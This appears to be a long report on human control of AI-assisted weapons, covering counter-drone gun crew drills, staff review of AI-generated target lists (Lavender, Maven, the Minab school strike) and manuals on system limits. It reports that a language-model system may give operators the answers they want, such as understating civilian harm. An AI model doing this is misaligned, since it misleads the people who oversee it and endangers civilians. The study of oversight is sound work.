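The crew first checks that the equipment works and that its settings match the orders. The main danger is habit, because an operator who has found the area limit correct on fifty evenings can tick the box on the fifty-first without reading the number. The procedure can make this harder by having the operator read the value aloud from the screen while the crew leader compares it with the commander's order. The leader should not read out the expected value first, because the operator would then only have to agree.

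The crew should also press the stop control and check that the gun responds, since nobody will notice a broken control until they need it.

The watch begins in semiautomatic mode. If the base defence commander authorises automatic mode, the crew leader repeats the order with its expiry time, such as "automatic until 0220". The operator turns the switch, then reads the mode back from the display. These steps guard against mode confusion at the console, but Hawley blamed the F/A-18 shootdown on an order from battalion headquarters. Anyone who orders the gun to "ready" should therefore first have to ask which mode it is in. The procedure should also reserve certain words for orders that can lead to a shot.

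### Consent and veto

In semiautomatic mode the crew works by consent, since a person must approve each shot. In automatic mode it has only a veto.

| | Consent | Veto |
|---|---|---|
| When the operator must pay attention | When the system asks for a decision | Throughout, because any alert may lead to a shot |
| What must fit into the time available | Noticing the request, checking it and approving it | Noticing the planned shot, checking it and stopping it |
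| What sets the deadline | The target's approach | The system's countdown, which may be shorter |
| If time runs out | The drone may get through | The gun fires, perhaps at a friendly aircraft |

According to the ICRC's *Autonomy artificial intelligence and robotics*, a supervisor with a veto needs to understand the situation, have enough time to step in and have a working means of doing so. A unit can test whether there is enough time with a stopwatch. *Human–Machine Interfaces in Autonomous Weapon Systems* (Puscas, 2022), a study for the UN's disarmament research institute, reports that Patriot operators in 2003 had 10 seconds to veto the computer's choice. According to the British inquiry, the crew that shot down the Tornado had about a minute, so the two figures may describe different parts of an engagement. If the gun counts down for 10 seconds and a check takes 35, the operator may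 be able to stop a gross error, such as the gun turning towards the village, but cannot finish checking a label.

Cummings and Mitchell, in *Operator Scheduling Strategies in Supervisory Control of Multiple UAVs*, compared these arrangements in a simulated attack on enemy air defences. Twelve people, including students, reserve officer cadets and serving military personnel, each supervised four drones in two 30-minute sessions. In three versions of the software, the operator armed and fired the weapons, with differing amounts of help in planning. In the fourth, the computer armed and fired them, and the operator had up to 30 seconds to veto this. Chat messages occasionally removed a target from the list, and the experimenters counted how often a drone destroyed such a target anyway.

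This happened seven times in the busier session and once in the quieter one. Each person had about three chances to make the mistake in the busier session and about two in the quieter one, so the rates were roughly 7 in 36 and 1 in 24. The full report, *Mitigation of Human Supervisory Control Wait Times through Automation Strategies* (Mitchell, Cummings and Sheridan, 2005), states that the veto version led to more of these errors. The statistics do not support this, because only three people used each version and the differences between versions were not significant. The group with the least help from the computer also made more errors than the two middle groups. Drones did spend less of the session waiting for attention in the veto version than in the version with the least help.

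The experiment therefore supports limiting a supervisor's workload more strongly than it supports preferring consent in every case. It also suggests that overloaded operators should focus on fewer tasks at once. One operator who concentrated on two drones at a time missed three targets, while another who tried to manage all four missed six and left one drone circling for nearly five minutes. These are only two people, but a procedure can apply the same principle by listing the jobs to drop first in a raid, such as the log and routine reports, so that operators do not drop the checks instead.

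### The quiet hours

For the next two hours nothing happens, and the operator's attention fades. As a starting point, the crew can swap seats every half hour, the laboratory limit that Bainbridge cited. *Vigilance and Automation* (Wohleber et al., 2019) describes a dispute about such results. Sceptics point out that people who monitor for a living often get breaks, and that dull laboratory displays may themselves cause the decline. Others reply that automation turns operators into monitors however good the display is. Neither argument gives a time limit for a gun crew, but a unit could find its own by recording how quickly operators notice routine flights at different points in a watch, then shortening the watch if they slow down.

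Designers have also proposed messages that prompt the operator to check the system, but these are easy to ignore. Kahn and colleagues report that the driver in the first fatal American crash involving Tesla's Autopilot was watching a film and had ignored several alerts to keep his hands on the wheel. Mica Endsley, a specialist in situation awareness whom Puscas interviewed, thought operators need meaningful tasks instead. Britain's defence ministry has suggested that operators search for particular objects or investigate anomalies.

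Friendly aircraft use the base all night, which gives the gun crew a way to practise. The operator can identify each aircraft through the camera and say what it is before looking at the software's label. This keeps the skill in use and shows the crew how often the software is wrong at this base. *Referential Uncertainty in Human–AI Collaboration* (2026), which reviews earlier work on trust, reports that feedback about an AI's performance can influence people more than the AI's stated confidence.

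### The alert

At 0140 the radar detects a small object 3,000 metres away, and the crew has 83 seconds before the gun must fire. One expert told Puscas that it is difficult to make sense of a sudden event after a long quiet spell, "no matter how good the interface is". A short drill helps because nobody has to work out what to do first:

1. The operator reads out the mode and the seconds left.
2. The crew leader, whose screen hides the software's label, looks through the camera and says what the object is.
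3. Meanwhile, the operator asks air traffic control about friendly flights in the area.
4. The operator reads out the label.
5. If the camera supports a hostile label and air traffic control knows of no friendly flight, the operator fires. Otherwise the crew holds fire, unless the self-defence clause applies.

The value of this drill depends on how many errors it catches. Suppose that the software makes 100 recommendations to fire and that five are wrong:

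wrong shots = 100 × 0.05 × (1 − share of errors caught)

If the machine proposes five wrong shots, a reviewer who catches 80% of them lets one through, while a reviewer who usually defers to the machine and catches 20% lets four through. Both comply with a rule that a human must approve every shot.

| Review | Wrong shots per 100 recommendations |
|---|---|
| None | 5 |
| One reviewer who catches 20% | 4 |
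| One reviewer who catches 80% | 1 |
| The same reviewer, then a second who sees the first approval and catches 20% of what is left | 0.8 |
| The same reviewer, then an independent second who catches 80% of what is left | 0.2 |

Under the catch rates assumed here, a second reviewer who works independently removes four times as many of the remaining errors as one who has seen the first reviewer's answer. A unit would have to measure what its own reviewers catch. Two people who judge separately from the same blurred picture will still tend to miss the same errors, so they also need different evidence. The USS Vincennes had a whole team identifying aircraft, and its captain still received a false report that the airliner he then shot down was descending.

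Reviewers also reject good recommendations. If the first reviewer wrongly refuses one in ten of the 95 correct ones, the gun holds fire against nine or ten hostile drones to prevent four wrong shots. *AI Recommendations and Non-instrumental Image Concerns* (2025), an experiment on how concern for one's image affects the use of advice, shows how this can happen. Participants knew that the AI was right 85% of the time. The group with image concerns followed its advice 4.5 percentage points less often, and the group's accuracy was 2.7 points lower, at 78.2%, because the answers people substituted were right only about a quarter of the time. A unit that praised crews for overriding the machine might get a similar result.

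### Judging before seeing the label

Few experiments have tested these measures on soldiers. Konaev, Huang and Chahal (2021), in *Trusted Partners*, found that few American military research programmes on AI or autonomy studied trust directly, and called for experiments under operational conditions. *What is Human in Judgment?* (2026) comes closer than most, giving West Point cadets and members of the public 7 or 10 seconds to identify an aircraft with advice from an AI or a person. But it mainly compares cadets with the public, and cadets are not trained crews. Most of the other experiments below used civilians on civilian tasks.

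*AI Knows Best?* (2025) supports hiding the label from the crew leader. In the study, tutors and online participants made decisions about teaching. When the AI was wrong, people who had seen its suggestion, in any form, made significantly more errors than people who had not.

It may not be enough for one person to judge first and then see the label. Most of the volunteers in the drone experiments by Holbrook and colleagues deferred to the robot even though they had already answered. *Supporting Calibrated Reliance in AI-Assisted Decision-Making* (2026) examined 206 cases in which 27 people had first given a different answer from the AI's. The more confident they had been, the less likely they were to switch (an odds ratio of 0.58, where 1 would mean no link), after allowing for who was right. Confidence may therefore protect a first judgement whether it is correct or mistaken, so the drill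 sets a fixed outcome for disagreements instead of leaving one person to settle them.

The evidence for requiring a second source comes more from the accidents than from experiments. In the simulation by Cummings and Mitchell, participants received chat messages saying which targets to spare, but some did not act on them before a weapon fired. A procedure should therefore put the check immediately before the shot and require an answer that the operator can get only by checking, such as air traffic control's report for that minute.

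A question can also make people look for evidence against the label. *First Impressions* (2026) cites a study of diabetes prediction in which guided reflection alongside the AI's explanations reduced over-reliance and improved accuracy. In *Engaging with AI* (2025), questions from the AI made people more engaged but lowered their trust in it. The crew leader could ask, "What else could this be?" On this base, the usual answer is an inspection drone with a failed transponder, which air traffic control can confirm or rule out.

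### Confidence figures and explanations

Many designers would add a confidence figure to the label, but the evidence on whether this helps is mixed. In *Engaging with AI*, people performed better when they could see the AI's confidence. But in *Explainability and AI Confidence in Clinical Decision Support Systems* (2025), an experiment on breast cancer diagnosis, low displayed confidence made people trust the system less, agree with it less and take longer, and their performance fell slightly. In *Communicating Uncertainty in AI-Supported Nurse Scheduling* (2026), participants felt less confident when a forecast showed its uncertainty, but their confidence was not significantly related to their performance. *Referential Uncertainty in Human–AI Collaboration* describes research in which hedged wording made people accept less advice without making them more accurate.

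Confidence displays seem to change how much people rely on a machine more consistently than they improve people's judgment about when to rely on it. Puscas asks what an operator should do with an "87% probability" that a target is legitimate, and whether the screen should call it 13% uncertainty instead. A procedure can set the crew's response in advance. The screen shows "unknown" when confidence is below a threshold that testers have set, and the crew follows its drill for unknown objects, so nobody has to interpret a percentage while a drone approaches.

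Explanations look even less useful during an alert. In *AI Knows Best?*, wrong suggestions misled people even when the AI gave its reasoning. Tutors generally resisted them better than the online participants did, but the difference was not significant when the AI gave only written reasoning. *Referential Uncertainty in Human–AI Collaboration* cites another study in which explanations made people more likely to accept recommendations but improved performance no more than a confidence figure did. Explanations also take time to read, and Puscas warns that they can add to an operator's workload in intense combat. They are probably more useful in the debrief, where the crew can study why the software mislabelled something.

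Crews also cannot rely on feeling unsure to detect wrong advice. In *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026), about 200 people rated their confidence in their decisions from 1 to 7. The group averages were 5.80 to 5.86 after correct advice and 5.59 to 5.76 after wrong advice, and explanations made no significant difference to confidence overall. An instruction to call the crew leader "if in doubt" would therefore miss many errors. A better instruction would name events that both people can observe, such as a missing transponder reply.

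Trained crews may do better than these volunteers. *Survey for Categorising Explainable AI Studies Using Data Analysis Task Frameworks* (2025) counted nine studies that found automation bias and four that did not. The evidence of bias was much weaker when experts did tasks from their own work. The survey's explanation is that many online participants had little reason to check the AI. But the Patriot crews of 2003 accepted wrong labels even though they were doing their own jobs, with lives at stake.

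### Firing, stopping and handing over

When the gun fires, the operator and the crew leader will both naturally watch the target. The procedure should have the crew leader watch the surrounding airspace instead, because a friendly aircraft may be entering it. Either of them can say "stop", and the operator presses the stop control before asking why. A stop order helps only if someone notices the mistake in time, and nobody aboard the USS Gettysburg did.

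The procedure must also state what the stop control does. If the control cancels one shot but the software can still select the same track again, the crew has to block that track or leave automatic mode.

After a raid, people relax and forget the remaining steps. The most dangerous mistake is leaving the gun in automatic mode. The crew leader can set a timer when the commander gives permission, and report "semiautomatic, gun safe" when it goes off. If the commander calls when that report does not arrive, a crew that forgets is less likely to leave the gun armed until morning.

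When the watch changes, the new operator does not know what has been happening. The plant operators Bainbridge described came in early for this reason. The new operator could watch for fifteen minutes and then describe the mode, the faults and the current traffic to the outgoing operator, who corrects any mistakes. This reveals misunderstandings that would go unnoticed if the new operator only listened to a briefing. The crew should not hand over during an engagement or while the gun is in automatic mode.

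### Faults that no procedure can repair

Puscas describes Patriot's displays in 2003 as confusing and at times incorrect. However carefully a crew reads a display, they cannot tell that it is wrong if they have nothing to compare it with. Bad design can also cause competent people to make mistakes. Kahn and colleagues attribute the false warning of a ballistic missile attack on Hawaii to an interface whose menus did not clearly distinguish the options. They also describe the 2009 crash of Air France Flight 447, in which a flurry of alerts made it very hard for the pilots to recognise that the aircraft had stalled.

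Puscas says an interface must let the crew see what the system is doing (observability), understand how it will behave (predictability) and influence it (directability). For the gun, this means a display that always shows the mode, including at the commander's post. The screen must also show the next target and the seconds until firing, and the stop control must work within that time.

A simple screen may not meet these requirements. Puscas notes that many engineers think a tidy display merely hides a system's complexity from its users. If the screen showed only the word "hostile", the crew would not know that no friendly reply had been received from the drone because the gun's receiver was switched off.

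When an interface lacks something operators need, units often write a workaround into the procedure. Aegis crews, for example, had to compare altitude readings to tell whether an aircraft was climbing, which added a calculation when they had the least attention to spare. If a gun's display does not clearly show which mode the gun is in, or its stop control is too slow, the procedure should forbid automatic mode until engineers have fixed the fault. Only the commander should be able to lift that ban, and only in writing.

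### When there is no time

Crews will object that they cannot do all this in 83 seconds. Much of it costs them nothing during an engagement, because the start-up checks, mode calls and handover happen at other times. The drill also saves time by having two people work at once. If the camera check takes 15 seconds and the call takes 20, one person needs 35 seconds for each drone but two people need only 20:

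83 ÷ 35 ≈ 2.4 drones

83 ÷ 20 ≈ 4.2 drones

The crew can now check four drones that arrive together instead of two, if air traffic control can answer four calls in a row. The commander could then reserve automatic mode for raids of five or more. Against drones flying at 60 metres per second, the crew can check two instead of one. At 120 metres per second, the crew has about 21 seconds, which is barely enough to check one.

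Grounded Curiosity's *Operationalising human control* argues that autonomous systems may need to be designed and used at human speed. This is reasonable for a strike on a parked vehicle, where another minute often does little harm, but waiting for a person to respond to a ballistic missile may leave too little time to intercept it.

For threats that fast, the commander has to decide beforehand whether to accept automatic fire. One expert Puscas interviewed called a system that its operators cannot override "fully autonomous by neglect". The crew can still watch for aircraft entering the area and stop the gun if one appears. The procedure should leave out any check that the crew cannot finish. If it lists a 20-second check for a 10-second countdown, crews will learn to skip the check, and they may go on skipping it even when they have time.

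## Staff procedures for AI-assisted target selection

A gun crew has seconds to check a drone, but a staff planning a strike on a building usually has hours or days. A decision-support system can give the staff more time for each target by doing the clerical work. It can also reduce that time, because a commander who receives a target list in minutes may order more attacks without adding staff.

### From detection to approval

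Several staff sections handle a target before anyone attacks it, though armed forces divide the work differently. The latest public American doctrine is the Joint Chiefs of Staff's *Joint Publication 3-60* (2018). The Field Artillery Association's *Combined Lethal/Nonlethal Engagement Methodology* lists the steps as nomination, vetting, validation, listing and prioritisation. In vetting, analysts check that the intelligence about a target is accurate. In validation, the staff check that an attack would serve the commander's aims and comply with the law and the rules of engagement.

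Suppose a drone films six trucks beside a walled building in a town.

| Step | What people decide | What software may supply |
|---|---|---|
| Detection | Whether the trucks deserve a closer look | An alert that picks the trucks out of the video |
| Nomination | Whether to propose the building as a target | A ranked list with the building near the top |
| Identification (vetting) | Whether the building is a military depot | A summary of images, intercepted calls and old records |
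| Civilian-harm estimate | How many civilians an attack would probably kill or injure | A figure worked out from maps, population data and blast radius |
| Legal advice (part of validation) | Whether an attack on those facts would be lawful | A draft file with the evidence attached |
| Approval | Whether to attack, when and with what | Options that pair available aircraft with weapons |

The staff keep the evidence in a target folder, for which the Joint Chiefs of Staff have issued standards and a sample checklist. The staff also keep lists of places that forces may not attack or may attack only under restrictions.

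Wood and colleagues recount that computers have supported this kind of work since the 1970s, at first with decision trees. The American military now relies on Palantir's Maven Smart System, which combines more than 150 data inputs. Maven is used after the first intelligence reports and before the later reviews, according to *Inside the U.S. 'kill chain' that destroyed an Iranian school* (2026), a Bloomberg investigation carried by the Los Angeles Times.

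*AI Decision Support Systems*, by Rosen and Anderson-Samways, describes a hypothetical case in which a target prepares to move. An analyst asks the software for options that use only the aircraft already overhead. The software proposes a weapon with a larger blast radius and gives a new estimate of civilian harm, and the commander and lawyer weigh that harm against the risk that the target escapes. They are making a real decision, but only about the option in front of them, and they will not consider waiting until tomorrow unless someone thinks to raise it.

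### How an approval becomes empty

The commander who approves an attack relies on a file without seeing the location. If the software has gathered ten items that suggest a depot but missed the one that suggests a school, the evidence for a depot will look strong and nothing in the file will show that an item is missing. A reviewer given a ranked list can question the entries at the top but cannot easily see what the system left out.

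A wrong label can also weaken later checks. Suppose the walled building is a school, but an old record calls it a depot. The civilian-harm estimate may count only the people who live nearby because, according to the record, the people inside are soldiers. The lawyer correctly advises that forces may attack a depot, but the building isn't one. The commander may then take the low estimate and the favourable legal opinion as two more signs that the target is sound, although both depend on the same old record.

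Each desk may assume that another has checked a target's label. The lawyer relies on the analysts, the analysts rely on whoever maintains the database, and the commander sees that everyone has signed. Software gives them all another source to rely on, and automation bias inclines them to trust it. Opinio Juris' *AI-Enabled Targeting and the Structural Strain on International Humanitarian Law* (2026) argues that AI can amplify existing failures in this way even when it did not create the faulty intelligence.

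Rosen and Anderson-Samways recommend that operators carefully review each AI-generated target at every stage. That would help if each stage checked something different.

### Lavender and Gospel

The best-known reports of approvals without real review concern two Israeli systems, Lavender, which scores people, and Gospel, which proposes buildings. *'Lavender'* (2024), Yuval Abraham's investigation for +972 Magazine and the Hebrew news site Local Call, draws on interviews with six Israeli intelligence officers who had served in the Gaza war. They said that Lavender had marked as many as 37,000 people as suspected militants early in the war, and that reviewers often spent about 20 seconds on a person before authorising a strike, mainly to confirm that the target was male. They also said that a check of several hundred cases had found the system right about 90% of the time.

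A reviewer who spends 20 seconds on each target can approve 180 an hour. If the 90% accuracy figure held for all 37,000 people, about 3,700 of them were not militants. Checking each target's sex would catch only the women among them.

Gospel reportedly increased the number of targets the Israeli military produced. Aviv Kochavi, a former head of the military, said in 2023 that the military had once produced about 50 targets a year in Gaza and that with AI it produced 100 in a day. No comparable review time for Gospel's targets seems to be public.

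The Israeli military disputed this account. It told the Guardian in 2024 that it does not use AI to identify terrorist operatives or to predict whether someone is one. It described Lavender as a database for cross-referencing intelligence, and said that analysts must examine each target independently and confirm that an attack would comply with international law.

Abraham's sources are anonymous, and outsiders cannot check their figures. But the two accounts conflict less than they seem to. A written order can require independent examinations while officers spend 20 seconds on each one, particularly if the order does not state what an examination must include. Logs of the time spent on each file and the number of files reviewers rejected would do much to settle the dispute.

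### The school in Minab

On 28 February 2026, the first day of the American and Israeli war on Iran, two Tomahawk missiles hit a primary school in the town of Minab. They killed more than 150 people, at least 123 of them children. The United States has not publicly accepted responsibility, but officials involved in the Pentagon's internal investigation told Bloomberg that some Pentagon personnel knew within hours that American forces had done it.

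The school stood on land that had once been part of a military compound, and the main American targeting database still listed the site as a Revolutionary Guard facility. Builders had apparently finished separating it from the base by 2017, and a satellite image from 2018 shows painted walls and a football pitch. In 2019 an intelligence analyst recorded changes at the site in a system that was not connected to the main database. NDTV's *An AI 'Kill Chain' Was Behind US Strikes On Iranian School* cites a New York Times report that targeting officials used seven-year-old imagery that did not show the school. The public accounts do not explain how this fits with the 2018 image.

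Checking was also split between agencies. According to Völkerrechtsblog, which draws on press reports, the Defense Intelligence Agency supplied the outdated record to Central Command, which carried out the strike. Intelligence officers should have checked such an old record against imagery from a third organisation, the National Geospatial-Intelligence Agency. The New Arab's *US ignored intelligence warnings before deadly Minab school strike, report reveals* (2026) relays a CNN report, based on three sources, that senior officials ignored repeated warnings to re-verify old intelligence.

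AI's role is less certain. The officials told Bloomberg that some Central Command personnel relied too much on the AI in Maven and expected it to flag stale or inconsistent information. The investigation also found that Maven had reduced the time needed for much of the work of preparing target lists from hours to minutes. Palantir replied that it is not responsible for the underlying data or for identifying gaps in intelligence, and that no evidence shows its software was at fault.

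Semafor's *Humans — not AI — are to blame for deadly Iran school strike* bases its conclusion on its own sources. It adds that the military uses AI mostly to find unknown or moving targets, whereas the Minab compound was a fixed site the military had already identified. The New Indian Express' *How an AI-assisted 'Kill Chain' led to the Minab school strike* notes that no available reporting establishes that an AI system independently chose the school.

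These accounts are compatible if people created the bad record and software made it less likely that anyone would recheck it. But the record had been wrong for years, so a slower staff might have missed it too. The Pentagon had also cut Central Command's civilian-harm team from ten people to one, and nobody from the team reviewed the site. Such reviews were routine but not required, and it is unclear whether one would have caught the error.

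United Nations investigators concluded that the United States had failed to do everything feasible to verify the target. The Pentagon has said its own inquiry continues. The Straits Times' *Pentagon plans to hold report on Iran school strike past November midterms* reported in October that officials planned to withhold the findings until after the elections, and the findings did not appear to be public by early December. Most of what is known about Maven's role therefore comes from unnamed officials.

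### The unpublished doctrine of April 2026

The Pentagon approved a new edition of its targeting doctrine in April, weeks after the strike, although it is unclear whether the text takes the strike into account. The doctrine is unclassified, but the Pentagon has not released it. Bloomberg obtained the document and described it in June, in a report that NDTV republished.

A chapter on the future says that people now initiate actions, but it envisages "systems where AI initiates actions with human monitoring" and says the speed of war may require completely autonomous systems. The same document warns against relying too heavily on AI output without human oversight and says that relying on AI alone raises serious moral and legal problems. It calls for unambiguous ethical guidelines but does not supply any. A Pentagon official responded that a human is always in the loop for critical operational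 decisions and that the department's AI does not select or strike targets autonomously.

A staff procedure should list the actions that software may start by itself and require a named person to start the rest. Sending a drone to take another picture of the walled building wastes some fuel if the software is mistaken. But if the software adds the building to tonight's strike list unless someone objects, the staff's role changes from approving targets to vetoing them, and a busy reviewer who does nothing has in effect approved the target.

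### Time for each target

At a hearing in Washington in September, critics warned that AI targeting may move faster than people can authenticate it, as Oliverio (2026), in *AI military targeting may move faster than humans can authenticate, critics warn*, reported. A staff can work out when this happens. If software nominates 60 targets an hour and one person reviews them, each gets one minute. Suppose that a real check takes four:

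reviewers needed = nominations per hour × minutes per check ÷ 60

60 × 4 ÷ 60 = 4 reviewers

A single reviewer who takes four minutes per target can check 15 an hour, so the staff must cap nominations at that rate unless they add reviewers. If they do neither and 60 nominations arrive each hour, 45 unchecked targets accumulate every hour. After an eight-hour shift there are 360, which would take that reviewer another 24 hours to check. In practice, the reviewer would probably clear the queue by checking less.

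Extra reviewers may only move the delay to another desk, as these invented figures show.

| Desk | Minutes per target | People | Targets per hour |
|---|---|---|---|
| Identification | 4 | 4 | 60 |
| Civilian-harm estimate | 10 | 3 | 18 |
| Legal advice | 6 | 1 | 10 |
| Commander | 3 | 1 | 20 |

This staff can properly handle only ten targets an hour because it has one lawyer. It could accept a few more nominations an hour if the earlier desks rejected some, but it could not accept 60.

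American forces struck more than 1,000 targets in the first day of the Iran war. At four minutes each, 1,000 targets take about 67 hours, which nine people could finish in one eight-hour shift. A fixed site in a town needs much longer. At 30 minutes each, 1,000 such sites would take 500 hours, or about 63 shifts, and a one-person civilian-harm team would get through 16 in a shift. Because these sites are fixed, a staff can do most of this work in the months before a war and then check only for recent changes.

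### What software could catch

American forces made serious targeting errors long before this war. Crootof (2026), in *Blame the Pentagon, Not AI, for Preventable Targeting Mistakes*, cites a 2015 strike on an Afghan medical facility that killed at least 42 people and a 2021 strike that killed ten misidentified civilians. A staff without AI is therefore not a reliably safe baseline for judging one that uses it.

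Software could plausibly prevent some errors of this kind. It can compare every entry on a long list with recent images and public maps, which people rarely have time to do. Several targeting experts told Bloomberg they hoped for such checks, and the new doctrine says AI could corroborate data by comparing different sources. The Minab school was not hard to find. Semafor cites a Reuters finding that even Iranian business listings included it.

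Suppose a list of 1,000 targets contains ten civilian sites. An automated check flags eight of them, along with 5% of the 990 valid targets, or about 50. At 30 minutes per target, analysts can review the 58 flagged targets in 29 hours, compared with 500 hours for the full list. The 942 unflagged targets still include two civilian sites. The software can only help as long as staff keep checking those 942 as they did before, but they may catch fewer errors than they used to if they treat the absence of a flag as proof that a target is valid, as some Central Command personnel apparently did with Maven.

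There is little public evidence that AI targeting systems have reduced civilian harm. After the Minab strike, Palantir added a function to Maven that looks for reasons to disqualify a target. An unnamed person familiar with the work told Bloomberg that the function had already caught some anomalies, but gave no figures. Military leaders credit Project Maven with much faster strikes, according to the Brennan Center, an American law and policy institute, but faster strikes could increase or reduce civilian harm. The center also notes that many claims about the effectiveness of military AI remain untested.

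In older tests, Maven identified objects correctly about 60% of the time, compared with 84% for human analysts, according to Pentagon data published in 2024 and cited by Air Force Times. Its accuracy fell below 30% in bad weather or poor visibility. The software has probably improved since, and recognising a truck in a photograph is a different task from noticing that a record is out of date.

Software can also compare weapons quickly and suggest one that endangers fewer people. Rosen and Anderson-Samways warn, however, that a system built on a language model may give operators the answers they want, for instance by understating expected civilian harm. Researchers have seen this tendency in experiments, which is a reason to have someone outside the strike planning team produce or check the harm estimate. To measure the software's benefit, a force could give two staffs the same target files,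 some with known errors, and let only one use the software.

### A form that makes people check

Many approval forms need only a signature. A staff could require the identification desk to answer these questions instead:

> 1. What is this site used for now, and when did someone last photograph it?
> 2. Which two sources support your answer, and where did each get its information?
> 3. What would you expect to see if the site were civilian, and where did you look for it?
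> 4. Which facts came from the software, and which did you check yourself?
> 5. What have you not checked?

The first question would have exposed an old image at Minab. The staff should set a maximum age for images and send a target back for a new image when the existing one is too old. The second question keeps the analyst from counting a copied database or a software summary as a separate source.

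To answer the third question, analysts must look for contrary evidence. An analyst who wants to confirm a depot will look for trucks, but a school may also have trucks outside. The analyst learns much more by looking for a playground, a separate entrance or children arriving in the morning. This takes time, so the staff must include it in the four minutes or the thirty. Commanders can easily undermine this search by praising analysts for the number of targets they clear.

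The answers to the last two questions show staff at the next desk what they are relying on. If the analyst writes "I did not check who uses the building on weekdays", the lawyer knows that the legal advice depends on an unverified fact and can send the file back.

Recorded answers also let the staff test their own reviews. If 5% of nominations are wrong and reviewers catch 80% of those, they should reject about 4% of all nominations. The chance of rejecting none out of 100 would then be 0.96^100, or about 2%. A reviewer who has approved 100 in a row may have had an unusually good batch, but a supervisor should check the reviews. A second team can also re-examine a random sample of approved targets before the strike.

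Rosen and Anderson-Samways also want the military to keep a readable record of the software's reasoning. This would help investigators if the written reasoning matches how the model reached its answer, and they recognise that buyers would have to require that. A log of the records the software used, with their dates, is simpler and would have been more useful at Minab.

### Caps and limits on scope

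The staff should cap the number of targets at what the slowest desk can check, and record the check times used to set the cap. A commander who wants more targets can add lawyers and analysts, or choose targets that take less checking, such as tanks in open desert. Under a cap, a missile launcher may escape while it waits to be checked, and go on to kill people. The staff can move an urgent target to the front of the queue, but another target then has to wait, and the commander should not shorten every check to make room.

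Limits on scope determine which questions the staff may put to the software. *AI for Military Decision-Making*, a 2025 report from CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, provides a framework for setting these limits. Commanders using it examine whether a system has a well-defined scope, whether its data support its conclusions, and what the people and the machine can do together in the given situation. The report also distinguishes predictions that depend on physics from those that depend on human behaviour. Software may calculate quite well where a bomb's fragments will fall, but it has a much weaker basis for predicting who will be in the building at ten o'clock tomorrow.

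CSET recommends that commanders specify when, where and in what context a staff may use a system. An order for the town in the example might allow the software to find vehicles and compare images, but forbid it to score people or decide what a building is for. The order should also lapse if the staff move to a region that the system's data do not cover, because a model trained on desert bases may mistake an ordinary walled farm for a compound.

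The staff can set sensible limits only if they know what testers have found. KJZZ reports that six of the ten officials the Government Accountability Office surveyed about military AI projects said their teams had identified risks in operational use. CSET suggests that each unit appoint an officer to record and report AI errors, much as units already report accidents. The analyst who noticed the changes at Minab in 2019 recorded them, but the record did not reach the people choosing targets. The reporting procedure should therefore require the officer to correct the database from which the staff draw targets.

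## Manuals that tell operators what a system can and cannot do

Correcting a database helps the staff who use it, but gun crews have no database to consult and learn about their software's errors mostly from training and the technical manual. Before 2003, Army testers knew that Patriot misclassified aircraft, but the crews did not. A manual that tells crews about such errors is hard to write because different readers need different facts, and the people who know those facts work for different organisations.

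### Who needs to know what

In the counter-drone gun example, the operator, the crew leader and the base defence commander make different decisions, and each can use only the facts relevant to their own.

| | Operator | Crew leader | Commander |
|---|---|---|---|
| Decision | Fire, hold or stop, within seconds | Accept the check or call for help | Mode, area and time limit, often hours ahead |
| Modes | What the gun will do if nobody touches it | Which events end automatic mode | Which errors nobody is likely to catch in automatic mode |
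| Errors | What the software confuses, and how that looks on the screen | What other evidence to use when the label is doubtful | How many wrong labels to expect in a night |
| Conditions | Signs that rain, clutter or jamming is affecting the radar | Which faults nobody has repaired yet | Operating limits, and what testers never tried |

An average error rate doesn't much help an operator judge a single drone. It helps more to know that the software is ten times as likely to label a friendly drone hostile if its transponder is dead, because the operator can ask air traffic control whether a friendly drone has lost its transponder. The average rate is useful to the commander. If 30 friendly drones fly on a clear night and the software mislabels 1% of them, the commander should expect a wrong label about one such night in three. The crew may catch the error in semiautomatic mode, but in automatic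 mode the gun will probably fire on the friendly drone.

The commander also needs to know what the gun cannot assess at all, such as whether someone authorised a drone's flight or whether a shot is worth the risk to the village. In automatic mode, nobody else will consider these questions in time.

Confidence scores need more explanation than they usually get. Suppose that half the drones in the tests were hostile, and that nine in ten of those scoring 90 were hostile. A hostile drone is then nine times as likely as a friendly one to score 90. At a base where only one drone in 50 is hostile, there are 49 friendly drones for each hostile one:

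9 ÷ (9 + 49) ≈ 16%

The same score of 90 now means a 16% chance that the drone is hostile. A manual that explains the score as "90% certain" is wrong for this base, so manuals should state the mix of drones used in the tests.

Operators also need to recognise faults. Sailors on the USS Gettysburg described intermittent failures of its IFF equipment in which the picture went stale, replies did not match other tracking data, and some tracks spiralled, according to The War Zone's *How USS Gettysburg Ended Up Shooting Down A Navy F/A-18 Super Hornet*. A manual could show an image of each fault beside the normal display.

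The U.S. Navy has divided manuals by reader. Naval Sea Systems Command's *MIL-DTL-24784/3B, Associated Detail Specification* (2002), since replaced by a later specification, set out a four-volume manual for a ship's combat system. The second volume described what the crew and equipment do in each kind of mission, while separate manuals covered step-by-step operation. The fourth gave senior personnel a compact account of the system's capabilities and limitations in manual, semiautomatic and automatic modes. The command wanted this volume to cover weather, visibility, sea state and degraded equipment, but to leave out tactical advice so that officers could write their own doctrine from the facts.

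That volume is a good model for the commander's list, but it described how well the ship could counter expected threats. A writer could cover every such threat and still omit the friendly aircraft that the system mistakes for a threat.

### From test data to the page

Suppose testers fly 720 friendly drones past the gun, and the software labels 36 of them hostile. The developer can truthfully report an error rate of 5%, even if the rate was 1% in clear weather with a working transponder and 40% in heavy rain with a failed one. An operator facing those worse conditions needs the 40% figure, but a technical writer who receives only the overall rate cannot work it out.

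Small samples disappear in the same way. "No errors observed" sounds reassuring, but if it rests on 20 flights, the true error rate could easily be 10% or more. Even at 14%, testers would have about a one-in-20 chance of seeing no errors:

0.86^20 ≈ 0.05

More flights help, but they cannot cover every condition. The Department of Defense's *Developmental Test and Evaluation of Artificial Intelligence-Enabled Systems Guidebook* (2025) warns that comprehensive testing is no longer feasible for many AI components. Small changes in the input can change a model's output, and developers revise models quickly, so testers struggle to generalise from particular tests. A manual should therefore separate what testers measured from what they inferred, and list the conditions that nobody has tested.

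The company that built a model may never share some information about it. The Department of Defense's *DoD Manual 5000.101* (2024), which focuses on supervised learning and excludes generative AI, tells programme managers to give testers access to training data. Test organisations must also help write that access into contracts. Without the data, testers might find that the software confuses two types of drone but never learn that it was trained on very few examples of one of them.

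The same Department of Defense rules call for a model card, a short document describing a model's intended uses and its performance in various conditions. The card goes into the test strategy, and someone still has to rewrite it as a page that a crew can use.

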